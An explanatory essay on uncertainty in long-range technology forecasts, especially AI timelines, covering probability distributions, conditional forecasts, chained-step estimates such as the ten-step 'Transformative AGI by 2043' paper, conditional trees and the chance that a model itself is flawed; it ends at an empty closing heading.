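# Model Uncertainty and Conditional Reasoning in Long-Range Technology Forecasts, Including AI Timelines

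## What a model-based forecast of a distant technology says

A technology forecast predicts when people will be able to do something new, or how much it will cost. Energy planners forecast the price of solar power, chip makers forecast the number of transistors on a chip, and a growing number of researchers forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will match humans at most kinds of work. Forecasters looking a few months ahead can draw on similar questions whose outcomes are already known. Few such questions exist for forecasts spanning decades, so forecasters use models. A model is an explicit set of assumptions and equations that turns inputs into a forecast. The forecast is usually a probability distribution, which shows how likely different dates are, and it can be no more reliable than the model's assumptions.

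### An invented example

Suppose an aircraft maker wants to know when batteries will be able to carry an airliner across the Atlantic. Its engineers are unsure how much better batteries must get. They give a 60% chance that the aircraft needs four times as much energy per kilogram as today's batteries hold, and a 40% chance that it needs eight times as much. They are also unsure how fast batteries improve: energy per kilogram might double every five years (40%), every ten (30%) or every twenty (30%). Four times as much is two doublings, eight times is three, and the whole model is one line:

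arrival year = 2026 + (doublings needed) × (years per doubling)

If the two inputs are independent, their probabilities multiply. The chance of two doublings at five years each is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, and that combination gives 2036. The six combinations together form a probability distribution over years.

| Arrival year | 2036 | 2041 | 2046 | 2056 | 2066 | 2086 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of that year | 24% | 16% | 18% | 12% | 18% | 12% |
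| Probability of arrival by then | 24% | 40% | 58% | 70% | 88% | 100% |

Working models do the same with inputs that vary smoothly, often by drawing thousands of random combinations.

The median is the date by which the probability of arrival reaches one half, here 2046. Similarly, the 10th percentile is the date by which it reaches 10% (2036), and the 90th is the date by which it reaches 90% (2086). The late tail is the probability far beyond the median, such as the 30% that falls after 2056. The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2036, a decade before the median. The median alone does not show that the model assigns almost one chance in four to 2036, or 12% to a wait of sixty years.

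Readers of AI forecasts have run into this trouble. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might overtake human researchers during 2027, and many took the title as the predicted date. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Forecasts with similar medians can also differ widely at earlier and later dates. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the leading AI forecasts as they stood in 2022, including the researcher Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast, with a median of 2040, and that of the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, with a median of 2039. Cotra gave a 15% chance of arrival by 2030, while the Metaculus users gave 29%. Their 90% dates were 2077 and 2193 respectively, though Epoch AI filled in some of the figures in its review with fitted curves. Someone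 deciding what to do before 2030 would care much more about the difference between 15% and 29% than about the medians.

### Doubt about numbers, form and meaning

The battery table covers only parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers put into a model whose form the forecaster takes as given. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, including what it leaves out. The one-line equation assumes that the doublings never stop. If chemistry sets a ceiling at three times today's energy, the airliner never flies, and no choice of doubling time can produce that result in the model. The equation also leaves out lighter aircraft, which would need less from their batteries and might fly sooner.

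The forecast date also depends on how the event is defined. The arrival of a battery-powered airliner could mean a test pilot crossing the ocean alone, an airline selling the first ticket, or half of all crossings running on batteries. Engineers who agreed on every fact about batteries could still give dates decades apart if they had different definitions in mind.

A single rule, the law of total probability, lets a forecaster combine several possibilities into one figure. Divide the future into cases that do not overlap and that leave nothing out. For each case, take the probability of the event if that case holds, and multiply it by the probability of the case. Then add up the results. With E for the event, H₁, H₂ and so on for the cases, and the upright bar read as "given":

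P(E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + P(E | H₂) × P(H₂) + …

One way to calculate the probability of arrival by 2046 is to treat the two battery requirements as separate cases. If the airliner needs four times today's energy, it arrives by then at either of the two faster doubling times, which have a combined probability of 70%. If it needs eight times, it arrives by then only at the fastest doubling time, which has a probability of 40%. Weighting these results by the probabilities of the two requirements, 60% and 40%, gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, as in the table.

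The same arithmetic applies to uncertainty about whether the model's form is sound. Suppose the engineers give 80% to steady doubling, and think the chance of arrival by 2046 is only 5% without it. The overall probability is then 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.474, so the median moves past 2046. The 5% is the engineers' own judgement, because the model's equation only covers the case of steady doubling.

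### The main kinds of AI timeline forecast

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined level of ability. That level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, sorts the quantitative methods into surveys of experts, crowd forecasts, models based on computing power, and extrapolated trends.

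The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Even a forecast date taken from a survey is partly the product of a model. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst must then use judgement both to fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and to merge thousands of curves into one.

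A forecasting panel repeatedly surveys the same people. The largest on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year study of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Crowd platforms such as Metaculus accept forecasts from anyone and update continuously.

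Compute-based models usually measure AI progress by effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a better algorithm reaches the same result with half the operations, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. Effective compute equals money spent, divided by the price of an operation, times the efficiency of the algorithms. If spending doubles, the price halves and efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold. To forecast a date, the modeller also has to estimate how much effective compute the target ability requires, which is the hard part. Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report based its estimates on brains and evolution, and according to Epoch AI, they ranged from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations.

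Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend without modelling the process behind it. Forecasters most often cite the trend in time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a human expert needs for the task. An AI with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half the tasks that take an expert four hours, however long the AI itself takes. Sarma and colleagues give the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 as about seven months, with signs of a faster pace since. At seven months per doubling, a four-hour time horizon grows to thirty-two hours in under two years. Using the trend to forecast AGI also requires a separate judgement about what length of task amounts to AGI.

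### How far apart the answers lie

AI Impacts' newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up its respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the survey's median respondent, asked in December 2024, did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Other forecasters still cite the dates for human-level AI from the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the other extreme. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, gave forecasts for two milestones. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best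 human researchers without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

| Forecast | Made in | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans in every possible task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | All occupations become fully automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
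| AI Impacts survey (Todd) | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median about 2054 |
| LEAP experts (Sarma and colleagues) | 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Lower quartile 30%, upper quartile 81% |
| Metaculus (Sarma and colleagues) | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
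| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The dates range from 2027 to 2116, but the rows forecast different events. An AI that replaces the research staff of an AI company need not be able to lay bricks or nurse a patient, so a SAR in 2027 is compatible with machines that master every task in 2047. The forecasts also date from different times. The survey's 2047 reflects what researchers believed in October 2023, and the same question had produced 2060 a year earlier. The twenty years between the survey and the AI Futures Project therefore don't measure how much the two groups disagree today. Both forecasts about mathematics may already be out of date. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, as Todd reports, which would settle the LEAP question and make the survey's 2054 almost three decades too late.

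### What definitions explain

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or related concepts, from doing most economically valuable work to automating scientific research. They also separate three stages that forecasters conflate: a capability exists somewhere, firms put it into wide use, and its effects show up in the economy. One expert who predicts AGI by 2030 and another who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took two to four decades to appear. Software can spread much faster than electric motors, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so that lag is a poor guide to the length of the gap for AI.

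Their most striking evidence is the 69-year gap between two median dates from the 2023 survey, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Both came from one population surveyed in the same month. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the definitions, arguing that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the survey, which asked when occupations would become fully *automatable*. This depends on what machines can do, not on whether they have been deployed. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines outperform people in every possible task, it is difficult to see which occupation would take another 69 years to become automatable. A good part of the gap therefore looks like inconsistency, with people who think about whole jobs arriving at a much later date than people who think about tasks. AI Impacts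 noted the same split when it published the results, and added that individuals also disagreed a lot within each question.

Smaller changes in wording also matter. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of a single definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. LEAP's first report had a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute revised it after readers found an error involving a question framed as a metaprediction, a forecast of what other people will later judge to have happened.

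### What remains when the question is fixed

LEAP's mathematics question is about the Millennium Prize Problems, a short published list, so the experts had little room to disagree about its meaning. A quarter of them put the chance of a solution by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less, a spread that differing definitions cannot explain.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff of the AI company Anthropic whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among the public, 39% expected this, compared with 91% of the staff. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. The survey asked both groups the same question but did not control for what they knew. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the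 public, so the two groups have had quite different experiences of the technology. The percentages are consistent either with Anthropic's staff knowing something the public does not, or with the company attracting people who already believed in fast progress.

Experts also disagree, partly according to where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading AI companies about explosive growth, where AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This is a disagreement about the structure of a model, specifically whether to include such a feedback loop and how strong to make it.

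The AI Futures Project's estimates show how much it can matter whether a model includes the feedback loop in which automation accelerates later research. Lifland and colleagues used several methods in the same month to estimate when one milestone, SAR, would arrive. Their main model includes the loop. When restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of how much AI has already sped up progress, it gave a median of February 2027. A simple extrapolation of AI company staff's reports of how much more productive AI tools make them, which does not include the loop, gave mid-2028. The dates are more than a year apart, although the same team used the same definition and expects the event within about a year. All the group's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, while the AI Impacts survey asked its respondents to assume only that science continues undisrupted.

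## Conditional forecasts and the conditions they leave out

The assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much turns the AI Futures Project's dates into conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast is a probability that applies only if a stated condition holds. For an event E and a condition C,

P(E | C) = P(E and C) / P(C)

To forecast E conditional on C, a forecaster considers only the futures in which C is true and estimates how often E happens in them. If C turns out to be false, the forecast is neither right nor wrong, because it didn't cover that case.

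### What forecasters take for granted

Many conditions concern events outside the technology, such as there being no war that cuts off the supply of chips, no government that halts the work, and no pandemic that closes the factories. Others concern the continued supply of inputs. Effective compute has grown partly because companies spend more on chips every year, and anyone who extends the trend assumes that they will keep finding the money and the electricity. The most important technical condition is that the present method is enough. The battery airliner forecast assumes that the doublings never stop, and many AI forecasts assume that bigger systems of roughly today's design will eventually reach the ability in question.

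The categories overlap (a ban on chip exports is an outside event that cuts an input), but distinguishing them helps show what follows when a condition fails. If investment falls short, the modeller can enter a smaller number and rerun the model. A war or a new law usually means a later date, though the delay is harder to estimate. If the present method can't reach the target at all, the model's date has no bearing on the real one. The technical premise is therefore a condition of applicability, meaning that the model's output is informative about the world only if the premise holds. It is also the easiest kind of condition to overlook, because it is built into the equations and nobody has to write it down.

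### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 if there is no slowdown and 20% if there is one, and puts the chance of no slowdown at 70%. By the law of total probability, the overall chance is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48

A reader who quotes the conditional 60% as the forecaster's overall probability overstates it by twelve percentage points. This also moves the median from after 2035 to before it, because the probability by that year becomes 60% instead of 48%. A second forecaster who publishes an overall figure of 48% will then look more sceptical than the first, even if the two agree about everything.

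Knowing how likely the condition is still doesn't determine the overall probability. If AGI has a 60% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 70% chance of no slowdown, the overall probability of AGI could be anywhere from 42% to 72%, depending on how likely AGI is in a slowdown. If a slowdown can't make AGI more likely, the range shrinks to between 42% and 60%. Longer lists of conditions leave out more possibilities. Five independent conditions that each have a 90% chance of holding will all hold only 59% of the time.

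### Learning that a condition holds and making it hold

The 60% is the right probability for someone who learns that no slowdown took place. A minister deciding whether to impose one needs a different number, because governments are more likely to slow AI when it is advancing fast. The absence of a slowdown is therefore evidence that progress was unimpressive. The invented figures below reproduce the forecast above exactly.

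| Underlying progress | Chance of this pace | Chance of a slowdown at this pace | AGI by 2035 without a slowdown | AGI by 2035 with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 50% | 96% | 22% |
| Slow | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |

Someone who learns that no slowdown happened should lower the chance of fast progress from 50% to about 36%, which gives the 60% forecast. If the minister instead rules out a slowdown whatever the pace, her decision is not evidence about the pace, so the chance of fast progress stays at 50%. The chance of AGI by 2035 is then 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 68%. If she imposes a slowdown whatever the pace, it is 16%. Her choice therefore changes the probability by 52 points, although the two conditional forecasts differ by only 40.

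Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can infer little about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking how timelines would differ under different investment, strategic and diplomatic scenarios. Such questions need careful wording, because "if governments restrict chip sales" can mean either that the forecaster learns of a restriction or that somebody imposes one regardless of circumstances.

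### A change of condition in August 2026

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's authors were not all forecasting under the same condition. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had never been clear whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nothing held AI back. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention. In practice they had hardly thought about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. These different conditions may partly explain why the authors' earlier dates differed and why their forecasts changed over time.

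They decided to make all later forecasts conditional on AI going "as fast as is technically feasible". They consider this more informative than accounting for how likely slowdowns of various sizes are.

There are good reasons to make the forecast conditional on no government intervention. Their model covers compute, algorithms and automated research, but not legislation. Someone who knows more about politics can estimate the probability of intervention and use it to convert the conditional forecast into an overall one. A government deciding whether to intervene also wants to know what would happen if it didn't, and an overall forecast already includes a guess about its decision. An overall forecast could also make itself wrong if an alarming date prompted a government to slow development.

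But most people who use a forecast have to plan for the world as it will be, slowdowns included. The authors left them to estimate the chance of a slowdown, which depends on the forecast itself. The faster AI advances, the more reason governments have to step in, so the condition that no slowdown occurs is least likely to hold in the futures where the early dates look most plausible. The group also uses its model to predict the effects of policies that would pace AI development by reducing the available compute, and any such policy would make the condition false.

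The wording is also loose. Taken literally, the condition is never met, because no real company moves as fast as is technically feasible when lenders hesitate and lawyers ask for more time. By November the condition had become "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which a recession would not breach, although it could certainly slow AI down. In the headline of that update, Lifland and colleagues announced that it "looks like" the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, will happen in 2027 "after all". They stated the condition only in the text below.

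Adjusting a forecast for the model's weaknesses doesn't remove the condition either. The August model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 of the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Halstead thought this was too confident and gave 60% himself. His figure allows for factors missing from the model, but it still applies only if development continues at full speed. A reader who sees a 70% chance of no slowdown, and a 20% chance of AC by that date if there is a slowdown, should put the overall chance at 48%, by the same sum as before. On balance, the authors' choice to forecast on this condition seems defensible for a group that models technology, provided that they state the condition wherever they give the date.

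### A chain of ten conditions

Some forecasters build the whole forecast out of conditions. They list everything that has to happen before the event, estimate each item on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The arithmetic is exact for any events, whether or not they influence one another:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known example about AI. It was an entry in an essay contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest's definition of AGI was roughly AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stress that this is a much higher bar than massive progress in AI, or even superhuman AI that is expensive to run. They split the route to AGI into ten steps.

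| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
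| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The first five steps are technical premises and inputs, which together lower the probability to about 1%. The other five are possible derailments, mostly outside events, and together they reduce that 1% by about 62%.

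In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one author explained several of the paper's estimates. He thought a 60% chance of inventing the necessary algorithms by 2043 was reasonable because twenty years is not long, easier problems have taken longer, and AI scientists have often been overconfident about the pace of progress. He doubted that AI would learn quickly, because many skills require practice in the real world. Self-driving cars, for example, had learned more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment, since simulated roads are imperfect and real crashes are costly. The date of invention also matters, because algorithms invented only in 2038 would leave little time to train AI on nearly every human job by 2043.

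The AI Futures Project's milestones do not include cheap robots or a price per hour, so the 0.4% does not directly contradict that group's early dates. It is still an extremely confident forecast. The author argued that the product is small because of uncertainty, as the individual probabilities range from 16% to 95%. But a forecaster who is unsure about ten steps, and who is right that all ten are necessary, ends up 99.6% sure that the event won't happen. Whether that confidence is justified depends on whether all the steps are necessary and whether each probability fully accounts for the earlier steps.

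### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of the paper soon raised an objection from *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a post in which the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against listing stages, multiplying their probabilities and trusting the small number that results. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six hurdles with a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four. The remaining two, at 50% each, implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

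One error Yudkowsky described is to give later stages probabilities that ignore the earlier ones. A Trump who has already won four contests is a stronger candidate than the Trump of August 2015, and his odds at the fifth stage should reflect that. Yudkowsky argued that forecasters who know to make this adjustment still tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than experiencing it.

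When a commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that cheap AI and massive chip production go together, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed. They said their 46% for chips already took this into account and would have been much lower without the earlier steps. Their reply answers the objection that they treated the steps as independent, but it doesn't show that they adjusted enough. Another commenter noted that a 30% risk of derailment by war made sense while the world's chip supply was concentrated in Taiwan, but that Taiwan should matter less at that step, which assumes the world has already massively expanded chip production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that their estimate might lean too heavily on where factories stood at the time.

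A more damaging problem is that the event may happen even if some steps in the chain don't. Multiplying along the chain gives the probability that every step happens, which equals the probability of the event only if every step is necessary. The critic who pressed this point hardest in the forum discussion compared the paper to asking whether the sum of five bell-curve quantities will exceed its average, and answering 1 in 32 because each quantity has an even chance of exceeding its own. The right answer is one half, since a high value in one can offset a low value in another. Algorithms and hardware can offset each other in the same way. If better algorithms cut the computation for a task to a tenth, the same work needs far fewer chips. The authors answered that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. The critic replied that this doesn't remove the objection, and he was right, because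 the product of even carefully conditioned probabilities is still the probability that all the steps happen together.

The paper includes five events that could derail progress but no equally extreme events that could put it back on track, such as an international race to build AGI, an economic boom, or an expensive superhuman AI that makes the missing discoveries itself. Another commenter calculated that giving each of these three a 5% chance of success raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 14%, and that even 1% each raises it to about 3%. The figures are only illustrative, and the commenter admitted that if the world is going to miss the target by decades, a lucky event is less likely to make up the difference than an unlucky one is to cause such a delay. One of the paper's authors agreed that including such events gives much higher numbers and called it very reasonable to include them.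 The commenter would usually leave regulation out of the chain, to describe what happens if nobody acts. The AI Futures Project made a similar choice three years later.

Yudkowsky's remaining complaint was that people favour middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look impossible. Ten steps at 58% each multiply to about 0.4%, the paper's result, while ten at 80% give 11% and ten at 90% give 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have a good defence against this complaint. Their chain gives 41% for the year 2100, an average of about 91% a step, so they were willing to use high probabilities where they thought the evidence called for them, though this does not address the routes missing from their chain.

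Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds that frozen bodies could one day be revived had been Yudkowsky's other target, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that two examples were too few to condemn the method as a fallacy. Businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who pass each stage, and this works better than guessing the total. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used such chains all the time. Those cases differ importantly from AGI, though. An online shop, for example, has counted thousands of customers at every stage, and no customer buys without reaching the checkout.

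Forecasters can just as easily make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* shows how a long list of alternative routes can make an event look too likely. If an event has ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance, its total chance is about 18%. A forecaster who overestimates each route at 5% would put the total at about 40%. This objection applies to the three rescuing events in the forum comment as much as Yudkowsky's applies to the ten steps.

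Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked their critics to keep the ten steps and fill in their own probabilities. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* describes the same exercise, in which people put their own numbers into someone else's breakdown of a question to see what answer they get. This works well when two people disagree about a number, but it could not settle this dispute because the critics rejected the breakdown.

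### Conditional trees

Conditions can also serve the more modest purpose of identifying what a forecaster should watch. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for this, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested in *Conditional Trees* on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events in which each link shows how much more or less likely one event becomes if another happens. The forecaster doesn't have to list every necessary step, and an event in the tree can raise or lower the probability of the final outcome.

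The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee estimated the risk of extinction, named events that would substantially change that estimate, and said what the new estimate would be. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance, sometimes given an earlier event in the tree. The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates of the risk.

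The team ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change the final forecast. A simple version is the average size of the shift. Suppose the current estimate of some outcome is 10%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise it to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. The average shift is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 percentage points. An event that would raise the estimate to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening shifts it by an average of 1.6 points, so it is much less worth watching. Forecasters can also check their estimates for consistency, because the two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each condition, must average to the original 10%.

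McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in forty). For 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison was a little uneven, because people on the platforms choose questions that interest them in their own right, not as clues to extinction.

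The best question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffective response. By the superforecasters' own estimates, the answer would resolve only 6.3% of their uncertainty about extinction. The best platform question would resolve 0.3%. These scores measure how far eight people expect to change their minds, and they spent a minute or less on each question. The first questions resolve in 2030, which will start to show whether the forecasters do change their minds and whether they are right to.

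McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in a tree to be causal, so a high-scoring event may be only a warning sign, and preventing it may not reduce the risk. One of their questions asks whether AI systems will do serious administrative harm by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. This could raise a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk because it would show how carelessly institutions hand over control to AI. A government could prevent the freeze by banning AI from banking, but institutions might remain just as careless elsewhere.

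## The chance that the model itself is wrong

Every forecast from a model depends on the model being sound, which can't be checked from within the model. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4%, for instance, holds only if their ten steps are the right ones. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out what this implies for catastrophes with tiny probabilities, but its reasoning applies to any calculated forecast.

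Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors reached that figure through an argument, and the argument may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. The figure is therefore the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The authors can't escape by building this doubt into the argument, because the enlarged argument might also have a flaw. A reader who wants the actual probability needs two more numbers: the chance that the argument is unsound, and the chance of the catastrophe if it is. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound",

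P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

This applies the law of total probability again, conditioning on whether the report's argument is sound. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the second term is one in a million. The total is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

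Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields to show that flaws are not rare. Journals had retracted about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Hospital staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations, even though such errors can be fatal. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

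These rates measure different things, since the flaw behind a retraction often overturns the conclusion and a rounding error seldom does. None of them comes from technology forecasting, where modellers have to guess how systems that don't exist yet will behave. One in a thousand is therefore surely too low for a forecast of AGI.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues find the usual division between parameter and structural uncertainty too crude, because it leaves out arithmetical slips and failures of the background theory. They divide soundness into three parts:

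P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model built on it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. C is assumed not to depend on T or M. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics, for example, is false but accurate enough for many purposes.

Theories, models and calculations have all failed in practice. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out heat from radioactivity, which was then unknown. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected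 metric.

For an AI timeline, the theory might be that ability grows with effective compute, the model is the equations that turn compute into a date, and the calculation is the code. A forecaster who is 90% confident in the theory, 80% confident in the model if the theory holds, and 97% confident in the code should put the chance that the whole forecast is sound at about 70%.

### The collider case

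Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, based on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the galaxy without making stars explode unusually often. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

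The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, which supported the safety case's conclusion.

The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create black holes. Its defenders argued first that such black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, which would make cosmic rays a good test of their safety. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars. Ord and colleagues praised this design because a backup argument reduces the chance that the whole safety case fails.

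"Probing the Improbable" still concludes that the Large Hadron Collider's safety report should not be the last word. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, keeping the expected number of deaths below 1,000 requires a probability of disaster below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The paper finds no good grounds for assuming a number that low.

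Ord and colleagues' case is weakest on the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. Most mistakes in such an argument, like the one in the strangelet analysis, leave the world as safe as it was before. Ord and colleagues admit that this chance is the hardest quantity to estimate, and they offer their own figures only as illustrations. Their more general claim, that a reader can't accept an estimate of one in a billion as it stands, is much harder to dispute. They calculate that even someone who gives their argument only a 10% chance of being right should raise that estimate to about one in ten million.

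### Where the other number comes from

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it. But they point out that if a report gives a probability of one in a billion, practically any estimate that doesn't rely on the report will be higher. Doubt similarly lowers probabilities close to 100%. The 0.4% estimate for AGI by 2043 is low enough for doubt about the argument to matter. A reader who thinks there is a 5% chance that the ten-step breakdown is wrong, and who would estimate 20% if it were, arrives at about 1.4%, which is above the "less than 1%" in the paper's title.

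For less extreme forecasts, everything depends on the second estimate. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance of AGI by 2030. The forecaster thinks it has a 70% chance of being sound and would say 20% if it isn't:

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.035 + 0.06 = 0.095

The total is 9.5%, and almost two-thirds of it comes from the case where the model fails. The next table shows how the total changes with the forecaster's two judgements.

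| Chance that the model is sound | 2% by 2030 if it fails | 20% if it fails | 50% if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| 70% | 4.1% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% |

Like the engineers' 5% in the battery example, the 20% can't come from the model. The forecaster might take it from a survey of experts, a different model or general knowledge of how technologies develop. But a survey figure already includes the respondents' belief that the model might be right, whereas the formula requires the chance of AGI if the model is wrong. A second model may also share the first one's mistake. If both assume that more computation keeps producing more ability, the second is no safeguard if that assumption fails. The 20% is a judgement, and the forecaster should publish it alongside the model's output because it can matter more than the model.

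### Model-land

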